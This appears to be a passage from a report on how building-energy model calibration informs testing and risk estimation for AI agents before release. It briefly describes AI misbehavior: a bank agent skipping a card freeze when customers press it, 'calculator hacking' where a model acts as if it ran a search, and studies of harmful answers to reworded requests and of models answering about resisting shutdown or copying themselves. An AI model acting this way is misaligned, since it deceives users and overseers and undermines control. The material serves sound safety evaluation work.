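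They also don't show that signing the agreement caused projects to succeed. Successful projects tended to have motivated owners, builders with a contractual duty to reach the target, and engineers who monitored and tuned the building during its first year. The agreement was relatively ineffective where a city had made it a condition of planning permission, because its terms were too weak to enforce. Bell and Chapa, who are updating the Australian study with newer offices, also look to commissioning, tuning and maintenance to explain how buildings perform.

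Britain has much less evidence. In September 2025 an office building in Leeds, 11 & 12 Wellington Place, became the first to complete the British process, with five stars both at the design stage and in operation, according to the Better Buildings Partnership's *Leading the Way* (2025). Several other buildings had obtained target ratings, FM Business Daily reports, but none had yet shown that it met its target in use. One building is too few to estimate a success rate, and the first to finish may be one of the best managed.

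### Equivalent requirements for an agent developer

A developer who followed Guideline 14 would first have to show that the simulation reproduces the behavior of the agent already in use. For Riley, the bank's telephone agent, the developer would simulate last year's calls and compare the simulated failures with the recorded ones before using the simulation to predict how a new version will behave. The developer would have to state beforehand the acceptable error and the interval over which to measure it. The interval matters because Riley might skip the card freeze 30 times in a month, exactly as predicted, but all on one afternoon when the card service was slow. A monthly count would not show this, just as a monthly energy bill does not show that a timer is set backwards.

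The 5 percent limit itself would not transfer. Chance alone makes a count of *k* independent failures uncertain by about 1/√*k* of its value, so measuring a failure rate to within 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,500 failures. If Riley skipped the freeze once in every 1,000 calls, the bank would have to check about 1.5 million calls. For rare failures, a developer would need a much wider tolerance, such as a factor of two.

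When an agent is new and has no records, its developer could follow TM54 and publish a range of forecasts with the assumption behind each. Suppose that Riley skips the freeze in 20 percent of calls where the customer presses it to and in 0.1 percent of other calls. If 1 percent of real customers press it to, the overall failure rate is 0.3 percent. If 5 percent do, the rate is 1.1 percent, and if 20 percent do, it is 4.1 percent. The bank could then measure the share of customers who press Riley to skip the freeze, and use it to check whether a wrong forecast came from the assumption about customers or from the test of the agent.

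An agreement like the one NABERS uses would commit the developer to a measured outcome, for example at most one skipped freeze per 1,000 calls during the first year. An outside reviewer would examine the simulation and propose harder scenarios, such as a database outage during a call from an insistent customer. A different firm would count the failures after release. Because a failure might come from the model or from an error in the bank's records, the agreement would also have to separate the developer's responsibilities from the bank's. The base building rating similarly separates the landlord's energy use from the tenants'.

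The agent would also need a minimum amount of use. Australian offices have to be at least 75 percent occupied before the year of measurement counts, because results from a half-empty building are a poor guide to how a full one performs. An agent that handled only a few simple calls in its first year would pose the same problem.

The Australian agreements had a gap that would be wider for software. Developers sometimes sold a building before its rating was due, and the new owner had no obligation to take over the commitment, so some agreements lapsed without a result. Companies that build agents routinely hand them to customers who run them on their own systems. Unless those customers agree to count and report failures, the company's commitment would end at the sale.

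## Controlled tests of building models with known answers

A calibrated model can meet ASHRAE's limits with the wrong inputs, and for a real building nobody knows the right ones. Researchers have therefore set up tests with known answers. In some, they choose the inputs for an imaginary house, and a computer program generates its energy bills from them. In others, engineers predict the temperatures in a real house full of sensors before they see the measurements.

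### Why many wrong models fit

Suppose a building uses 60 units of energy a month for heating and 40 for lighting, but its model assigns 40 to heating and 60 to lighting. The meter records only the total, which is 100 and matches the model's total, so the NMBE and CV(RMSE) are both zero. The owner then installs lamps that use half as much energy. Ignoring the heat that lamps give off, this saves 20 units a month, but the model predicts a saving of 30.

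| | Building | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 60 | 40 |
| Lighting | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Saving from halving lighting | 20 | 30 |
| Saving from halving heating | 30 | 20 |

Engineers use the term "compensating errors" for wrong inputs whose effects cancel out. Here they lead to the wrong choice as well as the wrong number. An owner who can afford only one retrofit would pick the lamps, although halving the heating would save more.

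Such errors can survive calibration because the problem is usually underdetermined, with more unknown inputs than independent readings. *Calibration of multi-physics computational models using Bayesian networks* (2012) gives the condition for a linear model. Each reading supplies one equation, and if there are fewer independent equations than unknowns, infinitely many sets of values fit. In the example, heating plus lighting equals 100, which is one equation with two unknowns, and a year of identical months only repeats that equation twelve times.

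In a month half as cold, the engineer would see the error, because the building would use 30 + 40 = 70 units and the model would predict 20 + 60 = 80. But if a building's lamps and computers each use the same amount every month, the engineer can't separate them with any number of monthly bills and would have to put a meter on the lighting circuit.

*Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) describes a similar problem in traffic models. Researchers could not reliably estimate how drivers behave on an open road from recordings of mostly congested traffic, because changing the open-road settings hardly affected the model's output. The article says that low error and plausible inputs are arguably necessary for a successful calibration, but perhaps not sufficient. Both inputs in the lighting example are wrong even though they are plausible.

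Real models have far more than two unknowns. A typical building has around 3,000 parameters that an engineer could calibrate, according to *Evaluation of “Autotune” Calibration Against Manual Calibration of Building Energy Models*. Twelve monthly bills supply at most twelve independent equations for estimating them.

### The same errors in a forecast for an agent

This example uses invented numbers to show how compensating errors could affect a test of an agent. Suppose a deployed agent fails 20 times in every 100,000 replies. Fifteen of these failures follow a fault in a tool, and five happen because a user pressed the agent to break a rule. A simulation also produces 20 failures, but five follow tool faults and 15 follow pressure from users. A developer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the simulation was accurate.

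The developer then trains a new version that fails half as often after tool faults. The true rate falls to 7.5 + 5 = 12.5, but the simulation predicts 2.5 + 15 = 17.5, which is too high by a factor of 1.4.

| Change in the new version | True rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Half as many failures after tool faults | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Half as many failures under pressure | 17.5 | 12.5 |
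| Half as many after tool faults, 50% more under pressure | 15 | 25 |

*Failures per 100,000 turns.*

In the last row, the new version fails less often than the old one, but the developer would expect it to fail more often and might not release it. An error in the simulation cancels out of a comparison between versions only under certain conditions, such as when the new version reduces every kind of failure by the same proportion. A developer can check for compensating errors by counting failures by cause, both in the simulation and in use, as an engineer would meter a building's lighting separately.

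### A blind test of calibration

Judkoff, Polly and Neymark (2016), in *A Method to Test Model Calibration Techniques*, describe a way to find out whether a calibration method recovers the right inputs or merely produces a good fit. Real buildings are poorly suited to this. Researchers seldom have good data from both before and after a retrofit, and they can't know the true value of every input. They also can't separate an error in the calibration method from an error in the simulation program. Judkoff and colleagues therefore use the program itself to generate the data. One person, the test designer, knows the answers, and another, the calibrator, works without them:

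1. The designer describes a house and a set of retrofits, giving each input the value that an energy auditor would probably choose.
2. The designer looks for inputs that are both uncertain and influential, and sets a range for each.
3. The designer picks a "true" value from each range and keeps it secret.
4. The designer runs the program with the true values to produce a year of energy bills, then runs it again with each retrofit to get the true savings.
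5. The calibrator receives the auditor's values, the ranges and the bills from before the retrofit, and uses the same program to calibrate a model to those bills.
6. The calibrator adds each retrofit to the calibrated model and predicts the savings.
7. The two compare the calibrator's results with the designer's.

They compare how well the model fits the bills, how close its inputs are to the true ones, and how accurately it predicts the savings. A large disagreement on any of the three is a sign of compensating errors or some other fault. The lighting model above would fit the bills perfectly, but both its inputs would be off by 20 units and it would overstate the saving from new lamps by 50%.

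Judkoff and colleagues also suggest measuring the "benefit of calibration", or how much calibration reduces the error in predicted savings. The benefit can be negative, because an uncalibrated model sometimes predicts savings better than a calibrated one.

The designer can make the test as easy or as hard as necessary. Judkoff proposed starting with a single uncertain input, since a calibration method that can't find one value has a serious flaw. The next tests have two unrelated inputs, and then two correlated ones. A later test includes a month of constant cold without any sun. A person who knows building physics could use that month to work out how fast the whole house loses heat, and the test shows whether an automatic method can too. In October 2016, RESNET, an American organization for home energy services, published a standard for testing calibration methods. Judkoff chaired the group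 that developed it.

### Results for two simulated houses

Robertson, Polly and Collis (2013), in *Evaluation of Automated Model Calibration Techniques for Residential Building Energy Simulation*, ran such a test on an imaginary one-story, all-electric house in Las Vegas. They treated 59 inputs as uncertain, from the thermostat settings to the thickness of the wallboard. They drew 100 sets of true values at random and kept two of the resulting houses, called House A and House B here.

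The uncalibrated model predicted 25.6 percent too much electricity for House A. For House B its prediction was 4.7 percent too low, so it met ASHRAE's limit on error in the annual total before any calibration. But the total was close because the model predicted too much heating, which offset most of its error on cooling, where it predicted 6,145 kilowatt-hours and House B used 9,225.

Robertson and colleagues then tried 2,500 combinations of the 24 most influential inputs, setting each input to a low, middle or high value. With monthly bills, 73 combinations met the ASHRAE limits for House A and 142 did for House B. With hourly readings, 245 did for House A and 478 for House B. More combinations met the limits with hourly readings, even though these contain more information, probably because the hourly limits are twice as wide.

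The combinations that passed had similar values for some inputs but not others. Of the 73 that matched House A's monthly bills, 72 had a low thermostat setting for heating and 71 had a high one for cooling. Both were correct, since the true settings were 65.5 and 82 degrees Fahrenheit and the best guesses were 68 and 78. But air leakage was low in 33 of the combinations, in the middle in 15 and high in 25. The bills were enough to determine how the occupants used the thermostat but not how leaky the house was, which an owner needs to know before paying to seal it.

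Robertson and colleagues next compared four ways of calibrating the model. Three adjusted its inputs, while the fourth instead multiplied every predicted saving by the ratio of the actual annual bill to the predicted one. For each method, they added up the benefit of calibration across eight retrofits and a package that combined them.

| Method and data | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting inputs, monthly | 6,893 | 162 |
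| Adjusting inputs, daily | 6,638 | 2,171 |
| Adjusting inputs, hourly | 7,255 | 1,981 |
| Multiplying by the ratio of the bills | 6,672 | −1,206 |

*Total reduction in the error of the predicted savings, in kilowatt-hours a year. The first three rows are averages of three methods.*

In House A, the model predicted too much energy use all year, so almost any correction helped. The crude ratio did about as well as the methods that took thousands of simulations. In House B, the ratio was 1.05, so it raised every predicted saving by 5 percent, including heating savings that were probably already too high. This made the predictions worse than without calibration. Adjusting the inputs to match monthly bills hardly improved the predictions for House B, and one of the three methods made them worse. Daily and hourly data helped much more.

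One method also kept ten calibrated models with different inputs and used the spread of their predictions to estimate a range for each saving. Most of the ranges did not contain the true saving. For House A, monthly bills gave the narrowest ranges, but those ranges contained the true saving less often than the ranges from daily or hourly data. The ten models could give similar predictions that were all wrong, perhaps because calibration adjusted the same six inputs in each model and left the rest at the auditor's values. A developer who runs several simulations of an agent with the same tool simulator could likewise get consistent results that are all wrong in the same way.

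Robertson and colleagues concluded that the problem was "still significantly underdetermined" even with 8,760 hourly readings. They tested only two versions of one house, so the kilowatt-hours in the table may not be typical. Bertagnolio (2012), in *Evidence-Based Model Calibration for Efficient Building Energy Services*, reached a similar conclusion after calibrating models of an imaginary building and a real one in Brussels. Bertagnolio recommends measuring inputs directly where possible and ranking other sources of information by reliability, so that engineers don't replace a measured value with one that merely fits better.

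The two ASHRAE statistics are still useful. In *Suitability of ASHRAE guideline 14 metrics for calibration*, Garrett and New (2016) altered standard model buildings, calibrated models to the output of the altered versions, and tested whether models with smaller output errors also had smaller input errors. They concluded that the correlations supported the use of CV(RMSE) and NMBE, though they also suggested possible alternatives. This is compatible with the results for House B, because models that fit better can tend to have more accurate inputs even though any one of them may fit well despite inaccurate inputs.

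### Twenty-one teams and two real houses

In a computer-generated test, the calibrator starts from a correct description of the house and uses the program that generated the data. Engineers who model a real building can misread the plans or enter the wrong schedule, and their program may model the physics incorrectly. Strachan, Svehla and colleagues (2015) tested engineers and programs together in *Whole model empirical validation on a full-scale building*. The experiment was part of Annex 58, an International Energy Agency project on measuring how buildings perform.

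The tests used two almost identical houses in Holzkirchen, Germany. In a preliminary trial that kept both at the same temperature, their total heating energy differed by only 0.5 percent. The main experiment ran for two months in the summer of 2013. Nobody lived in the houses, because occupants would have added another large source of uncertainty. For much of the experiment, the blinds on the south side were down in one house and up in the other, so that the houses differed mainly in how much sunlight came in.

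For two weeks, an electric heater in each living room switched on and off in an irregular sequence, with pulses lasting from 1 to 90 hours. If it had run at the same time every day, its effect would have been hard to separate from the sun's. The irregular sequence made the two heat sources uncorrelated, which reduced the problem of underdetermination without changing the statistical method. In other periods, the researchers held the rooms at a constant temperature or left them unheated.

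Twenty-one modeling teams received a detailed description of the houses, the weather data and the heating schedule. Before seeing the results, they predicted the temperature of each room for the periods when the heat input was known, and the heat required for the periods when the temperature was known.

No team predicted temperatures to within 1°C of the measured ones, on average, in every room and period, although two came close. That is a strict standard, since the air near the living room ceiling was 1 to 2 degrees warmer than the air below, and Strachan and colleagues put the accuracy of the measured room averages at about 0.5 to 1 degree. But four sets of predictions were far off, most likely because of simple mistakes such as a wrongly entered heating schedule or a shifted clock.

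The researchers then released the measurements and let the teams submit again. Teams could correct mistakes or change an assumption if they explained why, but they could not tune their inputs just to match the data. Of the 14 new sets of predictions, most agreed well with the measurements, and most of the accompanying reports mentioned corrected input errors. One of the four outliers was now among the best at predicting total heating energy. Its program could evidently model the house, and the error had come from how the team used it. Even so, Strachan and colleagues caution that they could not always tell a user's mistake from a fault in the program.

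The first round is the better guide to the accuracy of design forecasts, because the designer of an unbuilt house has no measurements with which to find such mistakes. Accuracy in that round also depended heavily on the modeler. Given the same description of a simple, empty building, some teams were close to the measurements almost everywhere and others were plainly wrong. No program was clearly better than the rest, but the most accurate predictions tended to come from teams that modeled sunlight in detail. The teams reported ten ways of calculating heat transfer between indoor air and the walls. Developers of agent tests make comparable choices, such as which language model plays the user.

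The blind predictions also exposed a mistake by the organizers. Some teams were within 1 degree in every room except the kitchen. The organizers investigated and found that their description had left out an uninsulated section of ventilation duct that ran through the kitchen and cooled it. If the teams had been calibrating their models to the measurements, they could have matched the kitchen's temperature by making its walls leakier in the model, and nobody would have found the duct.

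One team's results also show why two errors may not cancel in a comparison. In the second round, the team predicted each house's total heating energy fairly closely. But its prediction was too low for the house with the blinds up and too high for the house with the blinds down, so it predicted the difference between the houses poorly. Strachan and colleagues suspect that the team had modeled sunlight through the windows wrongly, and sunlight was the main difference between the houses.

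Other people can reuse the measurements, and the UK government has used them to validate its Home Energy Model. But the results are now public, so a modeler can look up the answers first, and the exercise is blind only if someone prevents that.

### How well modelers judge what matters

Modelers also have to decide which inputs to measure or adjust. In one established calibration procedure, developed for ASHRAE, experienced professionals choose the 20 to 24 most influential inputs. Robertson and colleagues instead used simulations to identify the most influential inputs.

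Imam, Coley and Walker (2016), in *Are modellers literate?*, tested that kind of judgment. They described a real house to 108 building modelers and asked how much each of 21 changes to the inputs would affect its annual energy demand. They then made each change separately in a model based on measurements from the house, and ranked the changes by their effect in the model. The modelers' ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with this ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

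Many modelers also rated inputs as important that others considered irrelevant. *The building performance gap* (2017), the journal article on the same study, reports that a quarter of the modelers appeared to do worse than someone answering at random. Neither higher qualifications nor long experience improved their answers. Coley suggests that modelers get too little feedback, because they rarely compare their results with how the finished building performs.

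In *Model answer*, Diamond and Das Bhaumik, two practicing modelers, object to the conclusions the press drew from the study. They point out that the participants had to answer without their software, whose purpose is to work out how inputs interact. The effect of wall insulation, for instance, depends on how much heat people and appliances give off and on how well the ventilation works. They also note that designers of new British homes rarely use this kind of simulation commercially, so poor intuition among its users can't explain why those homes use more energy than their compliance calculations suggest.

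Both objections are fair, since the study measured intuition rather than the accuracy of finished models and did not estimate how much of the energy performance gap poor intuition causes. But Diamond and Das Bhaumik agree that good instincts help modelers catch mistakes. Instinct matters most when modelers calibrate by hand. If a prediction is too low, the modeler has to decide whether to change the insulation, the thermostat or the fan schedule, and any of these changes might make the prediction match the measurements.

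### Errors that the program shares with its test

Judkoff and colleagues call their method a "pure" test of calibration because the same program produces both the true data and the calibrated model. The test therefore can't reveal errors in the program's physics. If the program ignores the extra heat that escapes where a wall meets the floor (a thermal bridge), that heat loss will be missing from both the imaginary house and the model of it. A calibrator could recover every input and predict every saving exactly, and the program would still underestimate the heating needs of a real house.

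The twin-house experiment revealed two problems of this kind that a pure test would have missed. Some programs had no way to enter thermal bridges, and the developers of two programs discovered that they had miscalculated the heat radiated to the sky.

Judkoff and colleagues also describe a version in which several programs, preferably at least three, generate the bills, and the designer uses the average. This compares a program's physics with that of the others, but it can't reveal an error they all share. Finding such an error requires measurements from a real building. The twin houses supplied these measurements, but without occupants, who are a major source of error in the surveys of buildings in use.

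Computer-generated bills also contain no faulty meter readings unless the designer adds some, and in the Las Vegas test every true value lay within the range given to the calibrator. Engineers who calibrate a model to real bills have neither advantage, and they face the same compensating errors as in House B.

An agent developer could run a similar test. A colleague would build an artificial record of use with 15 failures after tool faults and five under pressure in every 100,000 turns, and the developer would try to recover those numbers without knowing them. A method that swapped the two numbers would be unfit for forecasting. A method that recovered them correctly would have passed only for tools that behave like the simulated ones. For example, a bank's real card service might sometimes freeze a card but report an error, so that the agent tells the customer the card is still active. If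 the tool simulator never does this, the failure will be missing from both the artificial record and the forecast, so comparing them won't reveal it.

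## What theory says about rare failures and unfamiliar situations

A simulation can miss a failure that is too rare to turn up in the number of trials the developer runs. It can also miss a failure because the conditions that cause it never occur in the test, and then more trials of the same kind don't help.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

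(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3 percent, though the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this kind of bound in 1983. Lower confidence takes fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers controllers that learn by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take 59. A single failure raises the 95 percent bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

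The same arithmetic shows how a large simulation can miss a failure that many users will encounter:

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost certain |

*For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.*

A test with no failures may also not distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. Kaur considers a test the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If one model fails on 1 percent of requests and another on 0.5 percent, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all.

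Testers can get more evidence from each trial by choosing attacks that work much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. By Kaur's calculation, if the unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 ordinary prompts and the safe model on one in 2,000, it takes roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models doesn't help testers tell them apart.

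### Trials that depend on one another

The 3/*n* bound applies to independent trials, and a test may contain fewer independent trials than runs. Suppose a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If all 10,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03 percent. But if the prompt almost entirely determines whether the agent fails, the developer has in effect run 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 percent.

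Rewording a prompt can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. Testers could have run the original wording thousands of times without seeing a harmful answer and still learned almost nothing about the risk from the reworded version.

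Running each prompt once isn't enough to find rare failures. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the failure in the table comes in bursts of ten, because a faulty tool affects every conversation in the same minute. Users would still see about 100 failures in a billion conversations on average. But a burst would occur only once in 100 million conversations, so a simulation that replayed one unbroken stretch of a million would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, instead of 10 percent. Drawing the million conversations at random from a much longer period would avoid most of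 this drop.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior must be for OpenAI's audit to find it reliably. They applied the calculation to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, which they sampled after its release. The threshold therefore applies to their check on real traffic, not to the earlier simulation.

They assumed that there were at most ten new types of misbehavior, and that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5 percent chance of missing one or more types at or above the threshold rate, or 0.5 percent for each of the ten. A type has a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times when its expected number of appearances is 20, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

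| Requirement | Expected appearances needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sighting of one type | 3 | 0.4 |
| Ten sightings of one type | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Ten sightings of each of up to ten types | 20 | 2.9 |

*Each row allows a 5 percent chance of a miss in total.*

The top row is the 3/*n* rule. Requiring ten sightings accounts for most of the difference between that rule and OpenAI's threshold. A type of misbehavior half as common as the threshold would have a 46 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A type just below the threshold would still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

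The calculation also depends on the audit catching any misbehavior that appears ten times. If the audit recognized only half of the occurrences and needed to recognize ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognize some type of misbehavior at all, no sample would be large enough. Williams and colleagues have limited evidence of what an audit can catch. Their audit of a simulated release identified "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but that is only one behavior and a relatively common one.

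OpenAI gives one in 200,000 messages as the limit for measuring how often a behavior occurs. That is lower than this threshold, probably because a grader already given a description of the behavior does not need ten examples to recognize it.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Some prompts come much closer to producing a failure than others, but a count of failures doesn't show this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

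The method assumes that if the highest probability of the behavior on any one prompt is written as 10⁻ˣ, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *x* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million tries (*x* = 6), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries (*x* = 4). Since *x* has fallen by a third, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is *x* = 2.67, or about one in 460. For the worst of 100,000 it is *x* = 1.78, or about one in 60.

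Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a nearly straight line under fairly general conditions.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to elicit the behavior being tested. They usually chose one fixed sentence of instructions as the behavior, because they could calculate its probability directly instead of sampling thousands of answers.

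The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

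The errors were much smaller, at 0.06 orders of magnitude, when the researchers forecast how models would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying themselves elsewhere. The researchers caution that a model's answers may not match its behavior in open-ended tasks.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and their small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. A developer going from a million simulated conversations to a billion real ones would also extrapolate by a factor of 1,000, but real users might write prompts that differ from the simulated ones. The forecasts are also sensitive to chance, because each depends on only ten prompts.

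### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common and then correct for that change. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample answers from the altered model, and have another model judge whether each one is harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

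Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten, with every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 50 harmful answers, each given a weight of 0.001 to correct for the increase. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful answers.

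Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. The two generally agreed, although their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures, because 10,000 samples contain only about one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries. They also left out prompts whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't check their lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

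The weights correct the estimate only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Even then, the estimate may be unreliable if some of those answers remain rare. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered model often fails in the first way but fails in the second only once in a million tries. Most samples of 500 answers will include only the first kind of failure and give an estimate of about one in 20,000, half the true rate. If a sample does include the second kind, that answer will have a weight of 50, and the estimate will jump to about 10 percent, roughly 1,000 times too high.

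Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the altered model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no initial examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they had established independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million, estimates from GPT-2 Small were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value 95 percent of the time. But GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the larger of the two models they tested has only about 2.6 billion parameters. Many of the events, such as certain tokens appearing in the text, were also much simpler than an agent's failure.

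A developer can oversample risky inputs as well as harmful outputs. Williams and colleagues propose doing this in future versions of deployment simulation. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations overall, but only when a tool has returned an error, which happens in one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate among those conversations is then one in 10,000. A developer who simulated 500,000 of them would expect to see 50 failures, and could divide their rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate. This works only if the developer guesses correctly which inputs are risky, because failures on other inputs would be as hard to find as before.

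The set of inputs also determines what the resulting probability means. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method works in stages, for example by finding the longest tenth of answers, generating more prompts that produce answers at least that long, and repeating. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. But a mathematical procedure builds the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they do not represent what people ask. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their probabilities are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions and are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

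### Conditions missing from the data

A self-driving car might almost never encounter snow in testing but then be sold to someone who drives in snow every day. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a risk estimate can be in such a case. Let ε be the share of test drives with snow, δ the share of the owner's drives with snow, and *L* the difference in the car's failure rate between snow and clear weather. Imagine two cars that behave identically in clear weather, only one of which is safe in snow. The chance that *m* test drives include no snow is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and without snow the results can't distinguish the two cars. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of them, any estimate of the owner's risk must have an average error of at least

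(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

In this example, one test drive in 10,000 has snow, and the tester runs 1,000 drives. If the owner always drives in snow and the unsafe car always fails in it, the average error is at least 23 percentage points. The tester would need about 30,000 random drives (3/ε, where ε is the share of test drives with snow) to have a 95 percent chance of including even one snowy drive. The result matters most for conditions that nobody has thought to test, because a tester who had thought of snow could choose to drive in it.

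The same problem arises with actions that an earlier system never took. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old system to estimate how a new one would perform. The standard approach weights each recorded action by the new system's probability of taking it divided by the old system's. Suppose a bank's old agent issued refunds in 0.1 percent of calls and its new one would do so in 10 percent. Each recorded refund then counts 100 times. In records of 100,000 calls, the estimate for a tenth of the new agent's behavior would depend on only 100 refunds. If the old agent never issued refunds, the calculation would divide by zero. The coverage condition rules this out by requiring that the old system had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

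Suppose Riley's bank gives a new version of the agent a tool for raising credit limits, which the old version lacked. Deployment simulation avoids part of the coverage problem because the new model writes the next reply, so the developer can see whether it tries to use the tool. But the old records contain no results from the tool, so a tool simulator would have to invent them. The old conversations also came from callers who knew, or quickly found out, that Riley could not raise their limit. Even millions of these conversations might not include a caller lying about their income to get more credit.

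Williams and colleagues warn that their results for successive GPT-5 models do not show that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Oversampling would not help if the old conversations never prompted the new model to use its new abilities. Jones and colleagues suggest that a small beta test can partly make up for such differences between old and new use, although people's use may still change afterward.

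### Five levels of evidence for a learned simulator

A simulator that learns from recorded data may be unreliable in situations the recordings rarely cover. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) examines world models, which learn from recordings to predict the result of an action. A driving world model, for example, generates video of the road ahead as a controller steers. Engineers can check the parts of a conventional simulator against physics or recorded data. But a driving world model learns mostly from people driving normally, so when a faulty controller swerves off the road, the model is extrapolating, and nobody has checked its prediction.

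Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. A simulator must satisfy each one before moving to the next:

| Level | What the simulator must demonstrate | What its results then support |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | Its output looks realistic | No claim about the controller |
| L1: Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes | The simulator responds to the controller, though perhaps wrongly |
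| L2: Envelope-declared | It is valid under stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and refuses inputs outside them | Claims within those limits |
| L3: Failure-attributable | Testers can separate its failures from the controller's | Explanations of failures at or beyond the limits |
| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality | Evidence of safety within the limits |

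They tried the lower levels on two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, each with a command for one of eight maneuvers, such as curving left or stopping. A separate program inferred from the generated video which maneuver the simulated car performed.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commands followed | 33% | 54% |
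| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic, but Epona followed commands better. Both did better than the 12.5 percent expected from chance, so both passed L1. A developer who chose Vista for its realism would have had a simulator that more often showed the car doing something the controller had not commanded. A controller could then fail the test because of the simulator's mistake, or pass because the simulator replaced its dangerous maneuver with a safe one.

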